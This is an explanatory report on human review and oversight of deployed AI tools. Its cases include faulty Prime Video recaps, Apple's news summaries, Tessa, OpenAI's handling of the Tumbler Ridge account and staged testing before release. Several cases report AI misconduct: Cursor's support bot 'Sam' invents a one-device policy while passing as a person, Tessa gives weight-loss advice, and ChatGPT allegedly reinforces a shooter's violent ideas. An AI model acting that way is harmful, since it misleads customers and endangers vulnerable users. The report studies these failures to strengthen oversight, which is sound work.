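Amazon had much less to check when its streaming service, Prime Video, began testing AI-generated video recaps of earlier seasons in the United States in November 2025. TechRadar's *Amazon is trialing using AI to generate recaps* reports that Amazon made the recaps in advance and for only five series, so staff could have watched them before release.

The recap of the first season of *Fallout* set its flashbacks in the 1950s instead of 2077, according to Thurrott. In its account of the final episode, one main character tells another to "die or join him". Advanced Television's *Prime Video scraps inaccurate Fallout AI recap* (2025) reports that fans objected because this changed the characters' relationship in a way that made no sense. Amazon had withdrawn the recap by 15 December, two days before the new season began. Engadget's *Amazon pulls its bad AI video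 recaps after Fallout fallout* reports that the recaps for the other four series were also gone, at least from the website.

Amazon had given Engadget no explanation at that point, so it isn't clear whether anyone had approved the recaps. If someone did, they may not have known the show. Its flashbacks imitate the look of the 1950s, so a reviewer who hadn't seen it could easily accept the date. Reviewers need to know the subject or have the source, here the script, in front of them. A wrong recap does little harm, but there were so few recaps that checking them would still have been worthwhile.

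Apple couldn't have used the same solution for its news summaries. An optional feature on its latest iPhones condensed incoming alerts, and the summaries appeared to come from the news organisations' own apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* describes one that falsely told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Computing's *Apple shelves misleading AI news alert feature* reports that another named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before the match had begun.

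There were far too many summaries for Apple's staff to read, and a news alert loses much of its value if it is delayed. But the BBC and the other organisations had already written, approved and published the original alerts, which Apple's feature replaced with slightly shorter, unreviewed summaries. The simplest safeguard was to show the original alerts unchanged.

Apple switched off its AI summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. The BBC had complained in December, and Apple had at first promised only to make the role of AI clearer. Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard no generative system can currently meet. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that companies have no systematic way, apart from human oversight, to guarantee that a model never makes things up.

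### Why reviewers miss errors

Human oversight doesn't guarantee accuracy, because of automation bias. A reviewer may accept a false statement because the machine wrote it, such as "noon" when the engineer's report says "midnight". She may also overlook something because the machine left it out, such as Elm Close, a street named in the report. Checking the draft line by line helps her catch the wrong time, but she will find the missing street only if she reads the report.

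The bias may well get worse as models improve. A reviewer who checks 50 drafts a day encounters about one error a day if 2% of drafts are wrong, which gives her a good reason to keep looking. If only 0.1% are wrong, she encounters one about every four working weeks, after approving nearly a thousand good drafts in a row.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than expected because they may rely on the first reviewer's approval. Two people who each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if both checked properly. If the second person, knowing that a colleague has approved the draft, reads it carefully only half the time and otherwise just signs, together they miss 12% (0.2 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1)). The supplement went wrong in a similar way, since the syndicator trusted the writer and the newspaper trusted the syndicator.

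We can't work out from the publishing cases how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody counted the mistakes that reviewers caught before publication. A company can measure this for its own staff by planting known errors among real drafts and removing any that get through before the drafts go out. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 80%, with a range of roughly 67% to 89% after allowing for sampling error. The planted errors should include omissions, since a test made up only of wrong figures would overstate the performance of reviewers who never open the source.

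The company can use the same test to compare ways of working. It might ask reviewers to write down the streets and times from the engineer's report before they see the draft, so that they form their own view of the facts. Or it might give them ten drafts at a time instead of fifty. Both changes take time, so the company should check whether they raise the detection rate before relying on them. A test with fifty planted errors would show only a large improvement, because a rise from 40 found to 45 could easily be chance.

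### Handing a customer to a person

In a live chat, the alternative to approving every reply is to pass some conversations to staff. The water company needs rules for when this happens, and each rule can fail:

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | "Can I talk to someone?" | The software recognises only certain phrases |
| The chatbot has failed twice | The customer rewords the same question | A new chat resets the count |
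| The subject is reserved for staff | A disputed bill | The customer never uses the word "dispute" |
| The search finds no relevant page | A leak in a shared pipe | The model makes up an answer |
| Many customers report the same thing | Brown water all over one district | Each chat looks ordinary by itself |

The CFPB found that some banking chatbots recognise a dispute only if the customer uses specific words or phrasing, which is especially hard on people with limited English. Even when a chatbot recognises the dispute, it may just repeat the account information that the customer says is wrong.

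The staff member who takes over should get the whole conversation, including anything the chatbot has promised. A summary saves time, but one written by a model may omit an important detail, so the transcript should come with it. The customer should get a case number to use if the connection drops.

One complaint to the CFPB shows what can happen without such a record. A chat agent told a bank customer that it would open a dispute and that provisional credit would arrive within 48 hours. The credit didn't arrive, and a second agent confirmed that the first had never opened the dispute. The second agent made the same promises but couldn't supply a case number, and after another 48 hours the customer was explaining the problem to a third agent. It is unclear from the complaint whether these agents were people or software, but a record passed from one agent to the next would have helped in either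 case.

Some customers never reach a member of staff. One tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, but the virtual assistant kept leading them back to where they started, and they expected a late fee. Another spent two weeks trying to reach a person about a credit report that a lender couldn't open, while an application to refinance a mortgage was on hold. The CFPB cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per customer interaction. That saving gives companies a reason to make staff hard to reach, and customers usually don't discover how hard it is until something has gone wrong.

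The CFPB's evidence goes up to 2023 and comes from people with a grievance, so it can't be used to estimate how common dead ends are now. OECD's *AI Chatbots Posing as Humans Frustrate Consumers* describes companies that have removed the option of a human agent, but it is a summary written by software and gives no numbers.

A hand-over button is also useless if nobody answers. Suppose the water company gets 1,000 chats an hour, 5% of them go to staff, and each takes eight minutes. That is 400 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep nearly seven people constantly busy. When a main bursts, there will be more chats and a larger share will need a person, so the company needs staff on call. At night, it could take a message and promise a reply by a stated time.

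### Cursor's invented rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that switching between devices logged them out. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users who contacted support got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was a chatbot, and there was no such policy. eWeek quotes the invented rule as "one device per subscription", supposedly a core security feature.

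Users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and some reportedly did. A co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised on Reddit for the bot's answer and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

Two of the triggers in the table might have caught this. Cursor had no document about a one-device limit, so a system that sent unsupported answers to staff would have stopped the email. Several customers were also reporting the same new problem, which usually points to a fault. Because support was answering by email, a person could also have reviewed replies before they were sent. An engineer would probably have recognised within a minute that the rule didn't exist, though customers with simple questions would have waited longer.

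Calling the bot Sam made things worse. Customers who know that software wrote a reply may ask for a person to confirm it, but they have no reason to ask if they believe a person has already answered.

### Tessa

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing a telephone helpline it had run for more than 20 years. Its staff had recently voted to unionise, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. The chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that the charity would begin to move towards automated support, including a chatbot called Tessa.

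Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who once had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot Tessa and soon received weight-loss tips, which can make eating disorders worse. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots.

Tessa began with a strong form of approval before publication. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a rule-based program, and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft told Michigan Public that the team had written every response in advance because AI wasn't ready for these users. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers, so the experts' approval no longer covered everything users might read.

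Thompson said that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it, but Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, said that the change was part of NEDA's contract. A clause requiring NEDA's clinicians to approve any new way of producing answers would have prevented this dispute and probably the advice as well.

Fixed scripts also had problems. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* questions whether Tessa was ever truly rule-based, because the chatbot also used an algorithm to choose its responses. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. If a person wrote that reply in advance, the wording was harmless, and the fault lay in choosing it as a response to her message. Reviewers who approve scripted replies therefore also need to test which messages trigger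 them.

An earlier warning came in October 2022, when NEDA passed on screenshots from another charity in which Tessa divided snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. That wording quickly disappeared. Rauws says it came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Either way, the complaint was a good reason to review everything else Tessa could say.

Once the helpline had closed, a user who needed more than Tessa could offer would have had to look for help elsewhere. NEDA later said it had decided on the helpline and the chatbot separately, and had never meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection. But Thompson's email to the volunteers had presented the chatbot as part of the change. A charity that closes its helpline can still direct people in distress to another one, but it should first confirm that the other helpline can take them.

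### Can users do the checking?

Companies that can't review every output often leave the checking to users and warn them that the tool may be wrong. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple added such a warning to the summaries it kept in other apps, put their text in italics, and let users switch the feature off from the lock screen. Italics show that software wrote a sentence, but not whether it is true. According to the BBC's analysis, giving generated text a prominent position suggests it is reliable. A small warning has to overcome that impression, and MyCity's more prominent notice still left business owners to work out which answers were wrong.

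Users found the errors in most of the cases above, but those users tended to know the answer already. A book blogger spotted the fake novels, fans caught the *Fallout* mistakes, and Maxwell recognised diet advice she had been given at age ten. Most people consult a tool because they don't know the answer. Cursor's customers couldn't have looked up the login policy, since only the company knew what it was.

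A source link helps a user catch an error only if she opens it, the page contains the relevant fact, and she notices that the fact contradicts the answer. If 20% of users open the link, 70% of the pages contain the fact, and 80% of the users who open those pages notice the conflict, users will catch about 11% of errors (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8). These figures are invented, but 70% doesn't look pessimistic given Oumi's tests of Google's AI Overviews.

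There is some indirect evidence about how often people check a chatbot's answers. The women who made decisions about sexual health based only on a chatbot's answers evidently didn't check them, and MyCity's users rarely clicked its feedback buttons, so a company relying on user reports would learn of few errors. Neither finding measures how many people open a source and read it. Deployers can count clicks on links, and could ask a sample of users what the page said.

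Tools that act for the user, for example by cancelling a booking, can ask for confirmation first. Many ask before every action of a certain type. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that users who are routinely interrupted learn to approve even the most serious requests without checking them, and cite research on automation bias and alarm fatigue going back to 1997. They propose asking only when the user's intention is unclear or the action could have serious consequences.

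Their guard model assigns probabilities to three decisions: carry out the action, ask the user, or refuse. If refusal is the most probable, the software refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(carry out) / (P(carry out) + P(ask))

and acts without asking only if q reaches a threshold. Suppose a travel assistant is about to cancel a hotel room, and the three probabilities are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Then q is 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5 the assistant cancels the room, and with a threshold of 0.8 it asks first. Raising the threshold leads to more questions but never overrides a refusal.

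General models have difficulty knowing when to ask the user. In Chen and colleagues' tests, even the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose correctly in only about 70–73% of cases. Small open-weight models went ahead without asking in more than 56% of the cases that called for confirmation. Two language models labelled the correct decisions, and the researchers settled disagreements and audited the whole test set. The scores measure whether models ask at the right moments, but asking doesn't help if the user clicks "Yes" without reading the question.

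The wording of the question probably matters too. A user may agree to "Do you want to continue?" without thinking, whereas "This cancels the room for both guests on 3 May, and you will lose £140" gives her specific details she can object to. It makes sense to ask her whether both guests have dropped out, because she knows. But she can't be expected to know whether £140 is the right cancellation charge, so the company has to check that figure itself.

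## Human review of flagged conversations

Companies have staff read some of the conversations that software flags. Users can check some things themselves, such as a hotel cancellation, but a user who is planning to hurt someone won't report himself. The chatbot has usually replied by the time a reviewer reads the conversation, so the reviewer decides what should happen next, which may be nothing, a ban or a call to the police.

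### From flag to decision

Suppose a man spends two evenings telling a general-purpose chatbot about the manager who fired him. He mentions where the manager parks and writes that "Friday will be different". He may be planning an attack or an angry speech, or he may be drafting a short story.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company flags and reviews conversations. It uses classifiers, reasoning models and other software to look for signs of danger in what people write and how they behave. Users and outsiders can also report cases, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and considers any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on it, or pass it on for closer review. If the case shows signs of serious real-world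 harm, investigators assess the risk against set criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

Somebody also has to decide which flags to read first. If reviewers work in order of arrival, the man's messages may sit behind hundreds of older ones about stolen passwords. Ranking cases by how bad the harm could be and how soon it could happen is better. Software that scores only severity would overlook the word "Friday", which makes the case urgent if today is Thursday. Each case should also move up the list as it waits, or reviewers may never reach the ones at the bottom.

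*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes another way of sorting cases, designed at the content-moderation company Zefr. When the automated judge lacks evidence, the case goes to a senior reviewer. When the company's rules are unclear, the case prompts a change to the rules or further training of the model. The distinction is useful because a senior reviewer can settle the man's case by reading more of the chat, but if the company has no rule on veiled threats, similar cases will keep coming back until someone writes one.

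The reviewer has several possible decisions, and none is safe in every case:

| Decision | What it can achieve | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Leaves an innocent user alone | The threat was real |
| Warning | Gives him a chance to stop or explain | He becomes more careful about what he types |
| Ban | Stops the chatbot from helping him | He opens another account |
| Contact with family or a friend | Involves someone who knows him | That person may be the one in danger |
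| Referral to the police | Involves people who can visit him and may know more about him | Officers visit someone harmless |

OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. In April 2026, it was preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

The reviewer should record which messages she read, which criterion she applied, what she decided and why. If somebody overrules her, the record should also include that person's name and reasons. Without these details, the company can't find out later whether a mistake came from the software, the reviewer or the rules.

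OpenAI lets users appeal against its enforcement decisions. An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision, since people tend to defend their own judgement. Even an appeal that restores a user's account comes too late to prevent a police visit that has already happened.

### When a case needs a person

Software can close some flags by itself. As with the water company's drafts, a review is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. Let s be the probability that the automated verdict is right, c the cost of a review, and m the cost of an error that nobody catches. If the reviewer is always right, a person should look at the case when

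(1 − s)m > c

With c = 2 and m = 40, this holds when s is below 0.95, so a person reviews any verdict with less than 95% confidence.

Reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability r and a mistake costs m, the errors left after review cost (1 − r)m on average. Review is therefore worthwhile only when (r − s)m > c, where s is the probability that the software is right and c is the cost of a review. If r = 0.90 and a review costs 5% as much as a mistake, only verdicts below 85% confidence are worth reviewing. If automation bias leads reviewers to approve whatever the software decided, r equals s, and review adds cost without preventing errors.

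m also varies widely. It might be 40 for wrongly dismissing an insult, but wrongly dismissing a planned attack could lead to deaths. If m is 40,000 for threats of violence, the rule requires a person to review every verdict with confidence below 99.995%, which in practice means every flag in that category.

The rule requires a value of s that matches how often the software is right, and language models estimate this poorly. Bachar and colleagues had nine language models apply moderation rules, and trained a small second model to predict whether each verdict was wrong. The second model used the probabilities the language model gave to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and any report that the evidence or the moderation rule was unclear.

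With GPT-4o mini as the judge on a collection of 1,680 English texts, the learned method sent 148 cases to reviewers, while the best simple rule, based on the gap between the two most probable answers, sent 331. Bachar and colleagues report that this cut the cost from $132 to $38.

The formula behind those dollar figures counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves out the cost of the error and then subtracts it again. By calculation from the published totals, each method caught about 100 of the 150 errors in the test. Without the double counting, reviews and missed errors together cost roughly $120 with the learned method, $220 with the simple rule, and $127 if the company accepts every verdict without review. The learned method therefore found about as many errors as the simple rule with fewer than half the reviews, but it cost only about $7 less than having no reviewers.

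That is mainly because the experiment set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, compared with 5% in the example above. At c = 2 and m = 40, the same decisions would cost about 2,300 with the learned method, 2,500 with the simple rule, and 6,000 without review. For serious harms, having people review cases seems to matter much more than the method used to choose them.

In tests on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the learned method's reported cost was lower than the simple rule's for several models, but not for the Qwen3 and Llama models. Each of these tests included only 45 errors, so small differences may be due to chance. The calculations also assume that reviewers make no mistakes, and single texts and videos are easier to judge than two evenings of conversation.

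### How many reviewers it takes

If a company gets 5,000 flags a day and each takes four minutes to review, reviewers need about 333 hours a day. A reviewer with six productive hours a day can handle 90 flags, so the company needs 56 people on duty. To cover weekends with staff who work five-day weeks, it has to employ about 78, before allowing for holidays and illness. Reviewers will spend many of these hours on false alarms.

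Those 56 people can handle 5,040 flags a day, which leaves almost no spare capacity. If flags double to 10,000, the backlog grows by 4,960 a day. After a week, nearly 35,000 cases are waiting and a new one will wait about seven days, so the man's Friday will have passed before anyone reviews his case.

A single busy day leaves 4,960 extra cases. The team can review only 40 more cases a day than usually arrive, so it needs 124 days to catch up. A news report about an attack could easily cause such a day, because people will discuss it with the chatbot. The company can train other staff to help or temporarily raise the threshold for minor categories.

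Ordering flags by urgency prevents delays in reviewing the most serious cases. If 1,000 of the 10,000 daily flags are urgent, reviewers can still read all of those the same day and let the others wait. But this makes ranking errors much more dangerous, since a real threat that the software marks as minor could wait for weeks.

Four minutes is also only enough for a first reading. If 2% of the 5,000 flags go to a specialist who spends an hour on each, the company needs another 17 specialists, who are harder to find than first reviewers.

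### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

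OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February. In June 2025 OpenAI's software detected the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

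Van Rootselaar also had a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. The company's system for detecting people who return after a ban had missed her.

OpenAI also confirmed that its staff had considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The Decoder, relaying the Wall Street Journal, goes further than the company's statements, reporting that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police over the user's descriptions of gun violence and that management decided against it.

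Families and victims filed seven lawsuits in April 2026. People who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) quotes David Eby, the province's premier at the time, who said the new lawsuits were OpenAI's fault for walking away from mediation.

British Columbia announced its own lawsuit on 21 September. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the province and the school district want OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a replacement school, and to make ChatGPT safer. They allege that the chatbot reinforced Van Rootselaar's violent ideas. Much like Adam Raine's parents, they also criticise OpenAI's written rules for instructing its models to assume that users have good intentions.

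The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) presents the main claims about the June 2025 decision, along with replies from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The claim about new accounts comes from Futurism.

| Claim in the lawsuits | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| The safety team recommended telling the police, and leaders vetoed it | The case didn't meet the threshold for a referral |
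| The decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer | He wasn't involved in it, and investigators don't report to him |
| The company put its reputation ahead of people's safety | It is untrue that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety |
| OpenAI told banned users how to open a new account | It tries to detect people who return after a ban, and will improve the system |

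Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a public letter for not reporting the account. The apology doesn't establish whether that decision broke the company's rules at the time, because he could regret it even if it followed them.

In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss 41 lawsuits, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that, according to the company, none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. When OpenAI filed the request, no court had ruled on whether the company should have called the police.

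*New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (CityNews, 2026) says the magazine Mother Jones found that the shooter and ChatGPT had discussed the use of a gun in a classroom, which may make the statement less reassuring. Both accounts can be true if the conversation never referred to her own school.

### The threshold and the power to overrule

Detection and review both worked in June 2025, when the software found the account and people read it, though the software later missed the second account. The dispute is about how much evidence justifies calling the police, and who decides when staff disagree.

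OpenAI's threshold required a risk that was both credible and imminent. Someone who describes shootings over several days may well be a credible threat without having chosen a date. The attack came eight months later, so even a reviewer who had known the date would have had trouble calling it imminent. A strict reading of the rule would therefore have prevented a referral, however good the reviewer's judgement was.

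OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Al-Sibai quotes its 2025 policy, under which it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. By April 2026, OpenAI said that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk. Reviewers can now find such a risk even if the user hasn't discussed the target, the means or the timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

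She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so it had probably begun before the attack. If the new criteria were already in force by then, applying them to accounts banned under the old ones might have led OpenAI back to Van Rootselaar before the attack. She does not mention such a check in her letter. A company that lowers its threshold should recheck at least the cases that narrowly missed the old one. This would take time, but specialists would need to review only the bans for violence, not every flag.

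A company also needs options between banning a user and calling the police. A ban stops the chatbot from helping the user, but it also ends a conversation from which a reviewer might have learned more. It protects the company from association with the user more reliably than it protects anyone the user might attack. The company could consult an outside expert in threat assessment, schedule another review of the case, or prioritize finding any new account the user opens.

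Who should make the final decision to call the police is harder to settle. If a single reviewer can do it, nobody can veto a warning for commercial reasons, but one anxious or inexperienced person can send officers to an innocent user's home. Executives can compare cases and get legal advice, but they know a referral may bring their company bad publicity. That gives them a conflict of interest, whether or not it influenced anyone at OpenAI.

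One compromise is to let senior reviewers make referrals themselves and require a manager who stops one to give written reasons. An outside expert could then examine a sample of the stopped referrals. This would add some delay and cost and wouldn't guarantee the right answer, but it would make later disputes about who overruled whom much shorter. The lawsuits currently depend heavily on OpenAI's internal records. According to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026), the province calls those records and the chat logs the most important evidence.

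Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. OpenAI's reviewers presumably also saw similar descriptions in the accounts of people who never hurt anyone. To judge the old threshold fairly, outsiders would need to know how many such accounts there were and how many the company referred. OpenAI could publish yearly totals without identifying anybody. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about referrals but did not promise any particular figures.

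### The case against calling the police more often

Suppose 100,000 conversations about violence reach specialists in a year, and 50 of them come from people who will attack someone. Under a strict threshold, the specialists refer 60% of those 50 and 0.1% of the rest, which makes 30 correct referrals and about 100 mistaken ones. Under a looser threshold, they refer 90% of the 50 and 2% of the rest. That adds 15 correct referrals and about 1,900 mistaken ones, or roughly 127 mistaken referrals for each additional correct one.

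These figures are invented, but attackers are surely a very small share of the people who write about violence. A referral also doesn't guarantee that the police can prevent the attack. Still, 15 attackers could kill many people, and most people would accept a lot of unnecessary police visits to stop a school shooting.

The harm from a mistaken referral depends largely on how the police respond. If an officer first checks whether the person owns a gun or has made threats before, most mistaken cases may be closed without a visit. Sending armed officers straight to the address by mistake can terrify a family or get someone killed. The risk is greater for people who are confused or in distress, because they may not respond to instructions as officers expect. A company should therefore tell the police what it saw and how uncertain it is, instead of just passing on a name.

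The company may also be wrong about the user or their location. People share accounts, write fiction and use software that hides their location. A hostile acquaintance could type threats on somebody else's phone.

More referrals could also deter people from asking for help. A man frightened by his own thoughts about hurting his brother might tell a chatbot before he tells a doctor. If he expects the police to come, he may tell nobody, and then the chatbot can't direct him to treatment. The stricter policy could then make an attack more likely.

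OpenAI accepts a version of this argument when a user is at risk of suicide. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that the company directs people who express suicidal thoughts to hotlines and, out of respect for their privacy, doesn't automatically refer them to the police. Threats to others are different because the person at risk hasn't agreed to anything and may not know about the danger. But the two kinds of risk can overlap, as they did in Tumbler Ridge, and a user who talks only about his own death may be planning to kill others first.

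When OpenAI explained in 2025 that reviewers might pass conversations to the police, Al-Sibai reported that people were "incensed". Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* describes users who had believed that no human would see their chats. The online anger doesn't measure how many people stopped confiding in the chatbot, and some of it may have come from surprise. A clear notice before a chat starts would reduce the surprise but might also make people more guarded.

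British Columbia rejects privacy as a reason for staying silent. It points out that OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, according to Tom's Hardware, and that the company's privacy policy allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI couldn't have contacted the authorities, but it doesn't address the worry that frequent reports would affect what the millions of people who read about them are willing to tell a chatbot.

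These objections support a high threshold for calling the police more than they support leaving the decision to a company's leaders. A company could keep such a threshold and still have independent experts apply it.

### What reviewers see, and what it does to them

A reviewer who sees only one sentence will misjudge jokes and stories, but showing reviewers everything exposes a great deal that the company has no need to know. British Columbia put Van Rootselaar's history at more than 4,000 pages, Infobae reports. Reading that at two minutes a page would take one person more than 130 hours. Reviewers therefore have to work from a selection, and the company can choose one that also protects the user's privacy.

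A first reviewer could see the flagged messages and a few on either side, but not the user's name or email address. A specialist could open more of the conversation after recording a reason, and only someone preparing a referral would need to know who the user is. This limits snooping and gossip, but the first reviewer may dismiss a case whose meaning depends on something written a month earlier. Software could search for related earlier messages and show them to the reviewer.

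OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to users' information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. A company should also log every conversation that a reviewer opens and check the log for any opened without a case number. A reviewer who recognises a neighbour or a former partner should have to hand the case to a colleague.

People outside the review team may also see flagged conversations. OpenAI asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's full chat history sealed, arguing that publication could harm the police investigation, while the province proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. OpenAI lost, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The public has an interest in these logs, but people who confide in a chatbot seldom consider that a court might publish what they wrote. The logs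 may also include details about relatives and friends who never used the chatbot.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how OpenAI used personal information in its chatbot's replies to Van Rootselaar and whether those replies could have influenced her behaviour. OpenAI has asked a court to review the commissioner's order to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

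The work can also harm reviewers. If one flag in ten is disturbing, a reviewer who handles 90 flags a day will read about nine cases of abuse, suicide or planned violence daily, or around 2,000 in a working year. Some reviewers will sleep badly or become anxious. Others will become numb, which may look like experience but makes them more likely to dismiss a real threat as ordinary anger.

Speed targets make both problems worse. If a manager treats the four-minute average as a limit, reviewers can meet it most quickly by dismissing anything complicated. The company would do better to measure how often a second reviewer agrees, and to give reviewers time after a bad case without making them ask.

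Other measures are cheap. Software can blur images until the reviewer chooses to see them, and summaries can spare her from rereading the worst passages, though she still has to check the original before making a serious decision. Staff can rotate between subjects and refuse those too close to their own lives. However, someone who spends only one week in five on threats of violence will take longer to learn to recognize them.

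Reviewers also need support after a decision turns out badly. A reviewer can follow every rule, dismiss a case, and learn months later that somebody has died. In his statement about the lawsuits, Kwon said he thinks about Tumbler Ridge every day, and the people who reviewed the account in 2025 may well do the same. Counselling helps only if what reviewers say in it is kept from their managers. If reviewers expect to be blamed for every missed attack, they will refer almost everyone.

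Shorter shifts are probably the most direct protection and the most expensive. Cutting each reviewer's time on flagged conversations from six hours a day to four raises the number of reviewers on duty from 56 to 84. If this and the counselling double the cost of a review from 2 to 4, the cut-off in the escalation rule drops from 95% confidence to 90%, and software closes more cases without human review. A company that leaves these costs out of c will send its reviewers cases that aren't worth the full cost of reviewing, which adds to the strain on them.

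## Testing before release and monitoring after it

Testing can find some faults before the public encounters them, instead of leaving them for reviewers. A careful deployer tests in stages, letting more people use the tool each time, and decides beforehand which results would stop the release.

### From test questions to a public launch

Suppose a gas supplier wants a chatbot to answer questions about bills, meters and safety. Its release plan might look like this:

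| Stage | What happens | The release stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | Software runs 400 questions that have approved answers | Any reply about a smell of gas lacks the emergency number |
| Expert marking | Billing and safety staff mark 300 replies to new questions | More than 5% contain an error that could cost a customer money |
| Red-teaming | Testers try to make the chatbot misbehave | They find a serious weakness that the team can't fix |
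| Closed pilot | 500 invited customers use it for four weeks | Anyone gets dangerous advice |
| Wider stage | 5% of customers get access, then 25% | Complaints per 1,000 chats exceed a set limit |

Software can repeat the first stage with little effort, but that stage covers only questions that staff thought of. Experts can judge replies even when there is no stored answer to compare them with. The pilot includes customers who misspell things or ask about three problems at once, and the wider stage includes enough people to reveal rarer faults.

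The company should write the stopping conditions before it sees any results, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It should also name the person who can stop the release. Even if the tool passes, its true error rate remains uncertain. If the experts find nine serious errors in 300 replies, the measured rate is 3%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 5.6% because of sampling error.

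GOV.UK Chat went through similar stages. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from Britain's technology department, describes two sets of test questions, one paired with ideal answers and the other with the categories that the router should choose. The second set helps developers tell whether a bad answer began with a misrouted question. Internal testers tricked early versions into unsuitable output, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), and the team strengthened the guardrails before the first public pilot.

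The team limited the later pilot in the app to 2,000 users and four weeks, after which it would withdraw access. The user cap restricted how many people a fault could affect, and the end date reduced the risk of the pilot becoming a permanent service without anyone deciding that it should.

### Simulated customers and replayed conversations

Before a pilot, a company can also test its chatbot on simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for chatbots that handle questions about bank cards. A language model plays the customer and reacts to each reply. Software simulates the results of any action the chatbot takes, so a mistaken order for a new card affects nobody.

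Nubank's developers state what a change should improve and what result would count as a pass. They run the same simulation on the old and new versions, and only a version that passes goes on to a live trial. In one such trial, a new chatbot raised the bank's customer satisfaction score by 36.69 points compared with its predecessor. The score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not.

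The new chatbot also handled a wider range of requests, so the simulation may not explain all of the improvement. Some of the paper's contributors work for Guardrails AI, whose simulator Nubank used. The automated judge for the new chatbot checked only whether it passed customers to staff unnecessarily. A chatbot that didn't pass on customers who needed a person could still score well, so the gas supplier would need to test for both errors.

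OpenAI tests new models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Software takes a past conversation with identifying details removed and cuts it off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model counts the faults. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

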